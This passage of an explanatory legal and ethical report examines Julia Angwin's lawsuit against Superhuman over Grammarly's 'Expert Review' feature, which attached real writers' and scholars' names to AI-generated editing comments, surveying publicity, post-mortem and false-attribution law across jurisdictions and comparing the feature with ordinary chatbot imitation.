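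Angwin asks the court to declare that Superhuman broke the law and to forbid it from doing so again. She also wants damages, legal fees, interest, and the return of everything the company earned by using the names. She does not name a sum, and her list of requests does not expressly include the extra damages available in New York.

The order forbidding further use matters less now that Superhuman has withdrawn the feature, but Angwin might still want it because the company described the withdrawal as a pause for redesign. Since January 2026, a California amendment called S.B. 683 has let a person suing under section 3344 ask for such an order early in the case. A company that receives one normally has two business days to stop using the name or image. If Superhuman had kept Expert Review running, someone in California could have tried to force it to remove a name within days.

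### How much money is at stake?

A company that violates Section 3344 owes each injured person $750 or their actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use that the damages do not already cover. Angwin's lawyers say there are "at least hundreds" of such people. If there were 500, the minimum payments would total $375,000.

That is a small sum for a company with $700 million in annual revenue. It is also far below the $5 million that has to be in dispute before a federal court can hear a class action on the main ground Angwin gives. With minimum payments alone, it would take about 6,667 people to reach $5 million. (She gives a second ground, which is that she and Superhuman are from different states and that her own dispute with it is worth more than $75,000.)

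Angwin would probably get the $750 minimum only once, however many comments appeared under her name. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company had put a memorabilia expert's name on 14,060 certificates of authenticity without his consent. He asked for $750 per certificate, about $10.5 million, but a California appeals court held that he was owed the minimum only once.

So most of the money would have to come from actual damages or profits. With 500 people, actual damages would have to average $10,000 each to reach $5 million. A court might base each person's damages on what they could have charged for a licence. Stephen King could presumably charge far more than $10,000 for the use of his name, but most historians could not.

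Under section 3344, plaintiffs seeking profits have to prove only the gross revenue that came from the use, and the company then has to prove its expenses. The class would need another $4,625,000 to get from $375,000 to $5 million. That is about 32,000 annual subscriptions at $144 each, if people bought all of them because of the names. If Expert Review accounted for only a twelfth of what subscribers paid for, as in an equal split among the dozen tools Casey Newton counted, it would take about 385,000 subscriptions.

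Neither number is implausible for a product with 40 million daily users. Angwin alleges that Superhuman earned "millions of dollars" from subscriptions that included Expert Review. That may be true, but she would have to connect the revenue to the names, and Superhuman will probably answer that almost nobody used the feature or subscribed because of it. Pixel Envy's *Grammarly Is Facing a Class Action Lawsuit Over Its A.I. ‘Expert Review’* also guessed, from the long silence before March, that few people had used it.

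New York law has no $750 minimum, so if it alone applied, class members would have to prove their damages or persuade a jury to award punitive damages. Under California's section 3344, the loser pays the winner's legal fees, which is a risk for both sides.

### Information or trade?

Shishir Mehrotra has said that the claims are "without merit". In an interview with The Verge, he argued that the feature credited people for their published ideas. The company might defend itself on the same grounds, by arguing that this was an informational use of their names, like a citation or a news report.

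The most useful ruling on this comes from the court where Angwin sued. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) ruled on a case against Lovo, a company that sold AI-generated voice-overs. Lovo employees had hired two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, through the freelance website Fiverr and paid them $1,200 and $400 for recordings. The employees told Lehrman that his recordings were for academic research and Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. According to the actors, Lovo then cloned their voices and sold the clones to subscribers under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. The actors found out when they heard what sounded like Lehrman's voice narrating a podcast.

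Lovo asked Judge Oetken to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. Oetken let the actors' claims under sections 50 and 51 go ahead. He used a broad definition of trade, covering any use "which would draw trade to the firm", and found that the voices could have helped Lovo win and keep subscribers. He also found enough of a link to New York, because the actors said that many of Lovo's customers were there and that Lovo had not excluded the state from its online marketing.

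Angwin's case is easier in one important way, because Superhuman used her real name, with a biography. Lovo had given the voices made-up names, so the actors had to argue that people could recognise them. Angwin says that Grammarly has thousands of users in the court's district and an office in New York City. New York allows one year to sue, and she filed less than seven months after the launch.

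Angwin's case is also harder than Lehrman's because Grammarly is not known to have put her name in an advertisement. The actors say Lovo used Lehrman's voice in promotional videos and made it the default in its software. Grammarly's launch announcement did not mention real people, and users saw Angwin's name only after opening the feature. Superhuman could argue that her name did not attract any customers. But Oetken's definition also covers keeping existing subscribers, and the names were the main difference between Expert Review and Grammarly's other tools. Kirchner's test gives a clearer example, because only subscribers could see the wording proposed under the name of the journalism scholar Marlis Prinzing.

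New York courts have long exempted news and matters of public interest from the statute. In *Finger v. Omni Publications*, a 1990 case, a magazine had used a photograph of a couple and their six children to illustrate an article on fertility research. Angwin's lawyers quote the decision in the complaint on the purpose of the law, but the family lost because the picture had a real connection to a newsworthy article. Mehrotra was therefore right that Nilay Patel could discuss him on a podcast without asking. The exemption gives less protection to invented material. In the 1960s the same court ruled for Warren Spahn, a baseball pitcher, against the publisher of a biography full of invented dialogue. Later courts have read that decision narrowly, but a comment that Angwin never made, in a product that is not journalism, looks more like the dialogue in Spahn's biography than like the photograph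 in the fertility article.

The *Lovo* ruling is only a limited guide. Other judges in the same court do not have to follow it, and it settled only that the actors could continue their suit. Lovo did not argue that its use of the voices was newsworthy or protected speech, so Oetken did not have to decide whether such a defence would work.

He did suggest that Lovo's customers could themselves be liable in New York, since they used the cloned voices in their own projects. Fast Company's *Grammarly is being sued for mimmicking experts without consent* (2026) asked Angwin's lawyer whether people who had used Expert Review could be liable too. "I can't speak to that at this time," he replied. The risk seems remote, because a student who read a comment under Angwin's name and changed a sentence did not use her name for trade, and the name would not normally have appeared in the finished essay.

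### Free speech and transformative use

Superhuman could argue that the First Amendment protects advice about writing even when software generates it. California courts weigh free speech against the right of publicity by asking whether the use was transformative, meaning that the company added enough of its own expression to make the result more than the person's likeness. An artist who sold T-shirts with realistic drawings of the Three Stooges lost under this test in 2001 because buyers were mainly paying for the Stooges.

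The closest case involving AI is about Reface, an app that lets users put their own faces on celebrities in clips from films and television. Kyland Young, a runner-up on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued the app's maker, NeoCortext, under section 3344. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to dismiss the case because the company had not shown that the altered clips were transformative as a matter of law. A jury could reasonably decide that they were not, since Young still appeared in the roles he was known for.

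Angwin could make much the same argument. Expert Review presented her as an investigative journalist and editor giving advice on a piece of reporting, and it did not alter her name. Superhuman's best reply is that the advice was new and responded to each user's draft. But the clips in Reface were also new, with a different user's face in each. If the court followed *Young*, the question would probably go to a jury, which might decide either way.

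The defence works much better for stories. Fenwick's *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* describes a March 2026 ruling in which a California appeals court sided with Netflix against a drag performer who said that a character in the animated series *Q-Force* looked like her. The character appeared in one short scene of a ten-episode series. A novelist could probably write a scene in which Stephen King edits a student's essay, and readers would know it was fiction, but Expert Review offered its comments as advice for users to follow.

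The disclaimer would not be much of a defence either, at least against the New York claim. Telling users that Angwin has not endorsed the product can reduce confusion, but the statute requires her written consent whether or not anyone is confused. The disclaimer might reduce the damages, because users who read it would be less likely to blame her for bad advice. It could also hurt the company by showing that it knew it lacked the experts' endorsement.

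The disclaimer would have mattered more if Angwin had claimed false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, because confusion is central to that claim. The voice actors lost a similar claim against Lovo. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* explains that the judge saw the voices as the product Lovo sold rather than a way to show customers where the product came from. Grammarly did seem to use Angwin's name to show users where the advice came from, so she might have done better. The *Lovo* ruling may still have discouraged her lawyers from making the claim.

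### Did Superhuman know whose names it used?

Section 3344 covers only knowing use, which could make a claim difficult if a general language model picked the names. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Pixel Envy, Mehrotra wrote that the agent drew on "publicly available information from third-party LLMs". The company could say that nobody there chose Angwin or knew her name had come up.

The Ninth Circuit ruled against NeoCortext on a related point. It thought it reasonable to infer that NeoCortext knew it was using Young's likeness, because the company had made its collection of clips searchable by name and he was in it. Superhuman may never have had such a collection, but it had built software to display real people's names, and in September 2025 it was inviting users to type in the experts they wanted. A judge could decide that this was enough to show knowledge, even without evidence that an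 employee had seen each name. By 9 March 2026 Superhuman certainly knew that people were objecting, and Expert Review stayed up for about two more days. If a court counted only those days as knowing use, there would be little revenue to share out. The California common-law claim and the basic New York claim don't depend on what Superhuman knew.

Superhuman might also try to shift responsibility to the companies that supplied the language models. Section 230 of a 1996 federal law protects online services from many claims over information that somebody else provided. *Section 230 Covers Republication of Old Yearbooks*, by the law professor Eric Goldman (2021), reports that a California judge accepted that defence in 2021 from the genealogy company Ancestry, which had put old school yearbooks online. Later that year another California judge rejected it in the case that Tushnet described, because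 the defendant had not shown that whoever supplied its yearbooks meant them to go online. Section 230 fits Expert Review poorly in any case, because nobody had written the comments beforehand. The model generated them in response to prompts from Superhuman's software, and Superhuman decided to put people's names on them.

### Copyright pre-emption and the Ancestry cases

Several suits over yearbooks show how pre-emption might work. In March 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ruled on a proposed class action led by a former high school teacher, who said that Ancestry had used teachers' and students' names and likenesses to promote paid subscriptions. Bloomberg Law's *Ancestry.com Trims Suit Over Teachers, Students Likeness in Ads* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs had standing (enough of an injury to sue) and a plausible claim that Ancestry had misappropriated their likenesses. But the judge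 held that copyright law pre-empted some of their arguments, according to Law360's *Judge: Copyright Act Preempts Certain Arguments In Ancestry Photo-Use Suit* (2026).

The part about standing helps Angwin. The judge in the 2021 Ancestry case had dismissed a similar suit partly because she saw no real injury. If teachers in old yearbooks can now sue over the use of their names to sell subscriptions, a journalist whose name appeared on advice she never gave should be able to sue too.

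Pre-emption is a greater risk for people who object to the use of a photograph, because a photograph is itself copyrighted. In July 2026, a California federal court applied the rule quite broadly, holding that copyright law pre-empted a model's claim. She had posed for pictures advertising Megan Thee Stallion's swimwear and said she had agreed to their use only on social media, but the company also put them on billboards. Tushnet (2026), in *court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented to being in ad*, was inclined to disagree with the ruling.

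Angwin never agreed to anything, and she is suing over the use of her name, which copyright does not protect. In *Young*, the Ninth Circuit rejected pre-emption because the claim was about using the plaintiff's name and likeness to advertise an app. Oetken likewise wrote that the New York statute escapes pre-emption because it protects a person's identity. Superhuman could still argue pre-emption against one part of the case. Angwin's lawyers complain that the company analysed her published work to produce its advice, which sounds like a complaint about the use of her writing. A judge could reject that argument and let the rest of the case proceed.

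### Which state's law applies?

Angwin lives in New York, and Superhuman is based in San Francisco. Federal courts in New York generally decide right-of-publicity claims under the law of the place where the plaintiff lives. Under that approach, Angwin would keep her New York claim but could lose both California claims, along with the $750 minimum.

Angwin's lawyers seem to have expected this. They allege that Superhuman collected the information, built the tool and distributed it from California, and they mention that she has often worked there as a reporter. The argument is reasonable, since a state has an interest in what its own companies do. But New York's usual rule is based on where the person lives, not where the company acted.

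The same problem affects the whole class. If each person's claim depends on the law of their home state, the judge would have to compare the laws of many states, some of which protect names much less than New York does. Superhuman would then argue that the differences between class members outweigh what they have in common. The New York subclass is a sensible precaution. Many American journalists and authors live in New York, so even that group could be fairly large. Angwin's lawyers could also add a plaintiff from California to preserve the claims under California law.

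If only New York law is left, the unjust enrichment claim will probably be dismissed too. Oetken dismissed the same claim from the voice actors because the Civil Rights Law replaces all common-law claims over the unauthorised use of a person's name or image.

### Whose names did users see?

Angwin has screenshots and videos of the comments under her name, but nobody outside the company has such evidence for most of the class. If a general language model chose the names as it went along, the logs that Mehrotra described may be the only record of who belongs to the class. The company had not tagged those logs by name. Someone could still search them for names, but they also contain users' private drafts.

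In Ohio, a man sued Ancestry for using his yearbook photograph in its marketing. The judge at first let the case go ahead but ruled for the company in August 2024, after the evidence showed that the man's picture had never appeared in the marketing except when his own lawyer searched for it (Inside Class Actions' *Ohio federal court grants summary judgment on right of publicity* (2024)). Ancestry has since tried to build on such rulings, arguing in another case in June 2026 that "the mere capability of a platform" to show someone's record is not enough if no user actually saw it, as quoted in MLex's *Ancestry moves for judgment again in US privacy case* (2026).

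Superhuman could use the same reasoning against anyone whose name the software might have produced but never did. It could also point out that many of the known sightings came from journalists testing the tool. But Angwin's position is better than that of the man in Ohio, because Newton was not working for her when he found her name. The argument also fails if the logs show that students and office workers saw her name before March 2026.

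Winning an early ruling, as in the Ohio case, does not mean winning the case. Ancestry defeated another proposed class action in Illinois in January 2025 because the plaintiffs had no evidence that it had used their information for a "commercial purpose" as Illinois defines it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ancestry.com Defeats Suit Over Improper Use of Consumer Images* (2025).

### Where the case stands

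Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case as number 26 Civ. 02005, before Judge John G. Koeltl. By early December 2026, nearly nine months after Angwin filed it, there was no reported settlement and no reported ruling on whether her claims could go ahead or whether she could represent a class.

The case is not unusually slow. Lehrman and Sage sued Lovo in May 2024 and waited almost 14 months for a decision on whether they could continue. If Superhuman asks Koeltl to dismiss the case, he will probably rule on whether California law applies and whether displaying a name inside a product counts as trade. The two sides would normally exchange evidence, including the logs, after that ruling.

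### Would the NO FAKES Act cover names?

Angwin and the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, want federal law to protect people's names. The best-known bill in this area is the NO FAKES Act, which members of both houses of Congress reintroduced in April 2025. It has not become law.

As introduced, the bill would not have stopped Expert Review. It would give people a right over digital replicas of themselves, which it defines as highly realistic computer-generated representations that are "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". A written comment under Angwin's name contains neither her voice nor her face, so even a perfect imitation of her editing would fall outside the definition. The bill might have applied if Superhuman had given each expert a talking video avatar.

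Congress would have to write a separate rule against selling AI-generated words under a real person's name without consent. Adding the word "name" to the definition would not be enough, because a name is not a realistic representation of anyone. A separate rule would mean Angwin no longer had to argue over New York and California, and it would help writers in states with weak protection for names. It would also need exceptions for quotation, criticism, parody and fiction, or it could apply to a newspaper that uses software to summarise what a politician said. New York's courts have been working out similar exceptions to the state's statute for more than a century.

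## What protects the names of dead scholars?

David Abulafia's heirs could have done very little about Expert Review in court. The American states that protect the names of the dead mostly protect their own residents, and Abulafia lived in England, where nobody, alive or dead, has a general right to control the use of their name. The heirs' best hope was an English rule against false attribution, but they would have needed evidence that only Superhuman has.

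### New York and California

Section 50 of New York's Civil Rights Law covers only the living. The state later added section 50-f for the dead, but it covers only people who died on or after 29 May 2021, the day it took effect, as the law professor Tyler Ochoa explains in *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*. That excludes Carl Sagan, who lived in Ithaca, New York, and died in 1996.

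*N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*, whose current text is on Public.Law, lets heirs sue anyone who uses a dead person's name on a product or service, or to sell one, without the heirs' consent. The right lasts 40 years. The person must have been domiciled in New York at death, meaning it was their permanent home, and the name must have had commercial value then or gained it because of the death. The person need not have used the name commercially while alive, so the heirs of a New York historian whose books were still selling would have a fair argument that the law applies.

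Those heirs could claim $2,000 or their actual losses, whichever was greater, plus profits. That minimum would make them better off than Angwin, since New York sets none for the living. But they cannot sue over anything that happened before they registered their claim with the state. Mondaq's *New Yorkers Receive Postmortem Rights* points out that a company can therefore use the name freely just after a death. Verena Krebs found Abulafia's name in the tool five weeks after he died, when few families would have filed the form.

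Section 50-f also exempts works of "educational" value, and Superhuman could argue that advice to students is educational. The heirs could answer that Expert Review was a paid service, and that the exemption does not cover a use so closely tied to a product that it amounts to selling the product.

New York amended the section on 11 December 2025, according to the law firm MSK. The changes deal with digital replicas of dead performers, so they would not have helped a historian whose name was put on written comments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) describes a wider definition of a replica, and the new text also drops a defence for film-makers who added a conspicuous disclaimer. But a replica must still be a voice or a visual likeness, and a performer is someone who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living.

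California's equivalent, section 3344.1, also covers names and lasts for 70 years after death. AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024) reproduces the text, which again requires commercial value and allows no damages for uses before registration. Minimum damages are $750. A 2024 amendment added a minimum of $10,000 for unauthorised replicas of a dead person's voice or likeness in films and recordings, with exceptions for scholarship and some other uses, but it too doesn't cover written comments.

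The California statute does not mention where the dead person lived, but the courts have made that decisive. The best precedent for Abulafia is the Ninth Circuit's *Cairns v. Franklin Mint Co* (2002), about Diana, Princess of Wales. Franklin Mint sold jewellery, plates and dolls with her name and likeness, and her estate and memorial fund sued the company in California in 1998. The trial judge treated the right to her name and likeness as personal property, which under California's general rule follows the law of the owner's domicile. Diana was domiciled in Britain, which recognises no such right after death, so the claim failed. California's legislature then amended the statute to cover acts "occurring directly in this state", and the fund tried again but lost. The appeals court also upheld an order that the fund pay $2,308,000 towards Franklin Mint's legal fees, a risk that a historian's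 family would be unlikely to take.

Marilyn Monroe's estate lost in 2012 for a similar reason. She died in Los Angeles, but the case depended on whether she was domiciled in California or New York, according to Fordham IPLJ's *Marilyn Monroe’s Estate Doesn’t Own Her* (2012). New York had no post-mortem right when she died. Right of Publicity Roadmap notes that one district court has suggested an exception to California's residence rule, but the Diana decision remains the stronger authority.

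In most other states, protection also depends on domicile. Of the dead people known to have been in the tool, bell hooks may have the best American claim, because she lived in Kentucky, which protects the names of public figures for 50 years after death. Indiana and Washington protect people regardless of where they lived, which *Jurisdictional Haze*, a law review article, calls unconstitutional. But in 2014 the Ninth Circuit upheld Washington's statute as applied to a dispute over Jimi Hendrix merchandise sold in the state. Washington gives ten years of protection even to people whose names have no commercial value. Under the statute, Abulafia's heirs might therefore have had a claim over the tool's use in Seattle, but the Hendrix ruling was narrow and the minimum award is only $1,500.

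### England after death

English courts have refused to create an image right. The judge said so in a 2015 case that the singer Rihanna won against the retailer Topshop over a T-shirt, and told celebrities to rely on other claims. The usual one is passing off, which protects a trader's goodwill against misrepresentation. According to CMS's *Personality rights in the UK*, the claimant must show goodwill in the name or image, a misrepresentation that leads the public to believe there was an endorsement, and damage. The racing driver Eddie Irvine used this claim to win £25,000 from a radio station that had doctored a photograph of him.

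Even a living scholar would struggle with this. Fairhurst (2025), in *Common law*, rates the protection as fairly strong for people known for commercial collaborations and low for lesser-known people. After death, the law is untested. Osborne Clarke, in *Information about personality rights*, knew of no British case in which a court had entertained such a claim from an estate, and Ekaratne (2026), in *Undying approval?*, found none on a dead person's image in England and Wales. Ekaratne argues that goodwill could outlast the person without contradicting existing cases. Abulafia's books are still on sale, which his heirs could cite as evidence of goodwill, but they would still have to persuade a judge that users thought he or his family had endorsed Grammarly.

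A defamation claim might have suited a living scholar better. In 1931 the amateur golfer Cyril Tolley won a case against the chocolate maker Fry, which had advertised with a caricature of him carrying one of its bars in his pocket. The House of Lords accepted that people would think he had taken money for it, which was disgraceful for an amateur. A historian who disapproves of AI writing tools could similarly complain that students would think she had sold her name to one. But Grammarly's disclaimer might defeat her claim. Austin (2026), in *Tort Law Protections for Individuals’ Images in Commonwealth Jurisdictions*, describes a 1995 case in which two soap actors sued a newspaper that had printed their faces on pornographic bodies. They lost because the Lords assumed that a reasonable reader would read the whole article, which explained that the pictures were fake.

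Abulafia's heirs could not have sued for defamation, because in English law the dead cannot be defamed. Austin reports that an Indian court applied the same rule in 2023, when it rejected an attempt by a dead Bollywood actor's father to stop films about his son. British data protection law doesn't help heirs either, because it covers only information about living people. Nwabueze and White (2024) found in *Privacy law and the dead* that English law protects little of the dead's privacy beyond their medical secrets.

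Abulafia's executors may have inherited a data protection claim if the software used his name during the feature's first five months, when he was still alive. Under a British statute of 1934, most claims that a person has at death pass to the estate, though defamation claims do not. Nobody has reported seeing his name before March, so the executors would need Superhuman's logs to show that the software used it while he was alive.

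### False attribution

The most promising English rule is in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which gives people a right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as its author. The right applies even if nothing was copied. It lasts until 20 years after death, so Abulafia's lasts until 2046, and executors can enforce it. The person doesn't have to be famous. Norman Noah, a consultant epidemiologist, won under an earlier version of the rule because a magazine had added its own sentences to a passage credited to him. In 1998 the politician Alan Clark won against the Evening Standard over a parody of his diaries, even though the newspaper had named the real writer.

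Clark's case suggests that a small disclaimer would not have protected Grammarly. But a judge might decide that "Sharpen the opening" is too short to be a literary work, or that showing a comment to one user is not communicating it to the public. Superhuman would also argue that "inspired by" Abulafia does not mean "written by" him. The biggest problem for Abulafia's heirs is that nobody has published a comment under his name. Krebs's screenshot showed only that the software offered him as a reviewer.

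British law may change, though perhaps not in a way that helps dead scholars. In a March 2026 statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the government promised to consult on digital replicas that summer. In October, the chair of a parliamentary committee was still asking for a start date, according to the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026). By 30 November, the government was promising to start before the end of the year, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). The actors' union Equity, which organised the letter, wants rights over appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. It also wants everyone to be able to object to false attribution, the demand that would matter to writers.

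A bill that the MP Chi Onwurah planned to introduce in September 2026 comes closer to covering Expert Review. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, Onwurah explains that it would ban making a "digital twin" of someone without explicit consent. Her provisional definition includes simulations of a person's knowledge, personality and values, so it could cover an AI reviewer with no face or voice. But she suggests an exemption for deceased people, and few bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule, as hers would be, become law.

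### Germany and Denmark

German courts have protected the dead for decades. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a ban on *Mephisto*, a novel by Klaus Mann with a character based on the dead actor Gustaf Gründgens. It held that the state's duty to protect human dignity does not end at death. The courts also accepted that the need for protection fades with the memory of the dead person.

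In 1999 the Federal Court of Justice added a commercial right. Marlene Dietrich's daughter had sued a theatre producer who licensed the actress's name and picture for merchandise, including a special edition of a car. The court held that heirs could claim damages for such uses. In a later case about the actor Klaus Kinski, it limited this right to ten years. Relatives can object to serious attacks on a dead person's dignity for longer, but they can only have the attack stopped and can't claim damages.

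Wolf Schneider, the German journalist whose name heise online found in Expert Review, died in 2022, so his heirs have until 2032. He wrote well-known guides to German style, so his name would help sell writing advice. His heirs would have a better case than Abulafia's family has in England, though no German court has ruled on software-generated comments.

Denmark's approach is closer to the American bills on digital replicas. Harbottle & Lewis' *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights* describes a proposed Danish law that would give people copyright over their face, body and voice. The 2025 draft would have continued the protection for 50 years after death. Like the American bills, the law would not cover a person's name.

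### A respected scholar who was not a celebrity

Most of these laws protect a name's commercial value. Abulafia had won a major prize and written for a wide public, so he was better placed than most academics to meet a test of commercial value. A specialist known only to two hundred colleagues would probably fail it, even if she had lived and died in New York. Her name may still be worth using in a product like Expert Review, because a professor's title may impress a student who has never heard of her.

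The English rule on false attribution and the German protection of dignity suit scholars better because they do not require the name to have commercial value. A claim under either would probably not win enough money to pay for the lawsuit.

### Can anyone wrong the dead?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought that death could not be bad for us because we no longer exist when it comes. The same reasoning seems to apply to anything that happens after death, so if Abulafia no longer exists, Grammarly cannot have harmed him.

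The American philosopher Joel Feinberg resisted this in *Harm to Others* (1984). He defined harm as a setback to someone's interests, and argued that some interests can be defeated after death, such as those in one's reputation or the success of one's life's work. He imagined a woman who gives thirty years to a cause that then collapses, while her friends hide the news from her. Most people would agree that the collapse harms her although she never finds out. If so, Feinberg argued, it is hard to see why the same collapse just after her death would be harmless, since she would be unaware of it in both cases.

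George Pitcher argued in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that when an event after someone's death harms them, the victim is the living person they once were. A critic can object that no one exists after death to suffer the harm, and that it seems odd for an event to harm someone before it happens. Pitcher replied that no cause has to work backwards in time. If the world were destroyed under Ronald Reagan's successor, he wrote, it would already be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. Likewise, a later event can make it true that a living person's hopes were going to fail.

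Pitcher's answer solves the puzzle about time but leaves other doubts. Being the second-to-last president would not make Reagan worse off, and someone who thinks that only experience can be good or bad for a person will reject both of Feinberg's stories. Ernest Partridge took roughly this position in *Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect* (1981). He denied that the dead have interests, but still thought people should keep promises to them and carry out their wills. The living care what will happen after they die, and they can plan with confidence only if their society honours the wishes of the dead.

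The two views lead to much the same advice for Expert Review. On Feinberg's account, a bland tip about structure would hardly have set back Abulafia's interests, but a comment urging a student to adopt the view of the Mediterranean he had argued against could have. On Partridge's, the person with a reason to complain is the living historian who sees a dead colleague's name in a product and realises that hers may be next. Nwabueze and White discuss a legal version of this idea, ante-mortem anxiety, in which fear of what will happen after death limits how freely people live, and Krebs and her fellow medievalists had reason to feel that fear.

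Feinberg's and Partridge's views lead to different conclusions when nobody alive would ever learn of the misuse. Suppose the software gives bad advice under the name of a forgotten scholar to a student who deletes it. Feinberg could still say that it harmed the scholar, if only slightly, while on Partridge's view it is hard to find anyone except the student to whom it matters. A middle position is that Grammarly could wrong someone without harming them. A man who borrows a neighbour's coat without asking and returns it undamaged has not harmed her, but she can still complain. Nwabueze and White's sequel, *Privacy law and the dead* (2026), accordingly treats posthumous wrongs alongside posthumous harms. It argues that English law should protect the dead on the model of medical confidentiality and copyright, both of which continue after death.

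Austin notes that in tikanga, the customary law of the Māori, a person's reputation endures after death. New Zealand's Supreme Court referred to tikanga when it let a convicted man's appeal continue after he had died. But the country still does not allow defamation claims for the dead.

Abulafia's family could still be hurt by the use of his name. Nwabueze and White cite a case in which London police officers shared pictures of two murdered sisters, and the court recognised the relatives' distress at losing control over how others treated the women. A family that finds a father's name in a list of software reviewers has also lost control over how others treat him, though this is far less terrible.

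### Imitations of the dead

Most ethical writing on AI imitations of the dead is about services for the bereaved. In *An ethical framework for the digital afterlife industry* (2018), Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi compared the data that people leave behind to a body. They proposed that companies follow rules like those for museums, which must treat human remains with dignity and not merely as a source of profit. If the comparison holds, Grammarly's offence was using a dead man's name as a selling point.

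The comparison to a body fits scholars imperfectly. Unlike private messages, Abulafia's *The Great Sea* was published for strangers to read, argue with and apply to other subjects. If anything of his in Expert Review resembled a body, it was his name and professional standing rather than his books.

Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), distinguish the person whose data a company uses from the person who receives the data and the person who talks to the imitation. In one of their invented cases, a woman has a chatbot made to imitate her dead grandmother. After a free trial, it starts slipping advertisements into the conversation in the grandmother's voice, and the woman feels she has dishonoured her grandmother. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend consent from both sides and clear notice that the user is talking to an AI.

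The dead scholars in Expert Review had not consented, and arguably neither had its users, since they did not choose to hear from the dead in particular. Expert Review did not carry the main danger of chatbots that imitate the dead, that a grieving person will become attached to one. But the granddaughter would know at once that her grandmother never recommended a delivery service, while a student who had never met Abulafia could not tell what he would have recommended.

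### William Strunk and David Abulafia

William Strunk, the Cornell professor who wrote the first version of *The Elements of Style*, died in 1946. His name was reportedly in Expert Review too, and nobody is known to have objected on his behalf. California protects names for 70 years after death, a period that ended in 2016 for Strunk and in 2022 for John Dewey. Indiana protects names for 100 years, so Strunk may have rights there until 2046, though it is unclear who would enforce them.

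Time removes some of the reasons to object to using a dead scholar's name. Few people who knew Strunk can still be alive, and no reader will think he has just looked at their essay. Many users would not have heard that Abulafia had died, so they could have made that mistake about him. His family were also in the first weeks of mourning. Time also makes it easier for readers to check the advice against the scholar's work. Strunk's rules are in print and teachers have argued about them for generations, while historians have only begun to assess Abulafia's work as a whole.

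If the software invented a rule and attributed it to Strunk, however, the student would be as badly misled as by an invented comment from Abulafia. On Feinberg's account, Strunk's interest in his reputation also does not obviously shrink over time. The near silence about Strunk and Dewey therefore suggests that people were angry about Abulafia mostly on behalf of the living, or that they give the interests of the dead less weight than Feinberg's argument supports.

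Strunk is also famous because his former student E.B. White revised the book in 1959, after Strunk's death, and kept Strunk's name on it. White added a chapter on style, and the book, which most people now know as "Strunk and White", sold in the millions. Although White was adding to a dead man's work, he had known Strunk, explained his changes in the introduction, and had his own name on the cover, so readers who disliked the new advice could tell that he was responsible for it.

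## Is this different from asking any chatbot to imitate someone?

Casey Newton thought Expert Review was worse than an ordinary chatbot, but not by as much as he would have liked. He wrote that anyone can paste a draft into a chatbot and type "edit this the way Casey Newton would", and the chatbot will do it without his permission or paying him. It will not even add a disclaimer in fine print, as Grammarly does. Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar easily got Gemini to imitate him. Shishir Mehrotra used the same comparison to defend the feature, telling The Verge that it gave users "exactly the same experience" as a popular chatbot.

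Newton faulted Grammarly for taking something every language model can do, turning it into a feature with real people's names and charging for it. That description is fair, but it combines several differences between the two products that don't all matter equally.

### Expert Review and a chatbot compared

With a chatbot, the user chooses whom to imitate. Someone who asks for Newton already knows who he is and wants his opinion in particular, and she may notice a bad imitation if she reads his column. By the time Newton tested Expert Review, the software picked the names, and many users would not have heard of a misinformation researcher such as Claire Wardle. Grammarly was in effect recommending Wardle as someone whose opinion of the draft was worth having. The older version was closer to a chatbot because users could type names.

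The two products also show the result differently. A chatbot's answer appears in its own window, directly under the request for an imitation. Grammarly put a comment with Kara Swisher's name on it beside the draft, where an editor's comment would go. The chatbot's lack of a disclaimer therefore matters less than Newton suggested, because someone who has just asked software to imitate him doesn't need to be told that he isn't there. If that user pasted the answer into an email and told a colleague it came from Newton, the user would be the one deceiving the colleague.

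These differences are most of what matters morally, because they determine whether users take the advice as Newton's own or as a guess at what he would say. If Grammarly had asked users to type a name and had headed each reply "Our software's guess at what Casey Newton might say", Newton might still have disliked it, but he would have had little more to complain about than he has with ChatGPT.

Chatbot companies sell subscriptions too, so profit is only a difference of degree. Hardly anyone pays for ChatGPT to imitate Newton, and probably few people bought Grammarly for his name. The names did more to sell Expert Review, since without them it was just another AI feedback feature, and that closer link between names and sales may matter in court. But a free tool that put invented advice under Swisher's name would misrepresent her just as badly.

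A chatbot is no better than Expert Review, and may be worse, at letting people find out they are being imitated or refuse to be. Chatbot conversations are private, so Newton can't look up how many users have asked for an imitation of him. Grammarly at least offered an opt-out address for two days, and people discovered the feature only because it displayed the names. Newton was more worried about uses he can't see, by systems "smart enough not to tell us about it".

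Chatbot makers could train their models to refuse requests to imitate someone. But a model that refused to edit like Newton would probably also refuse to help a student practise writing like Hemingway or a comedian write a parody. One private imitation does Newton very little harm. It is reasonable to let people ask for one and still object when a company offers it unasked, under his name.

### When users supply the name

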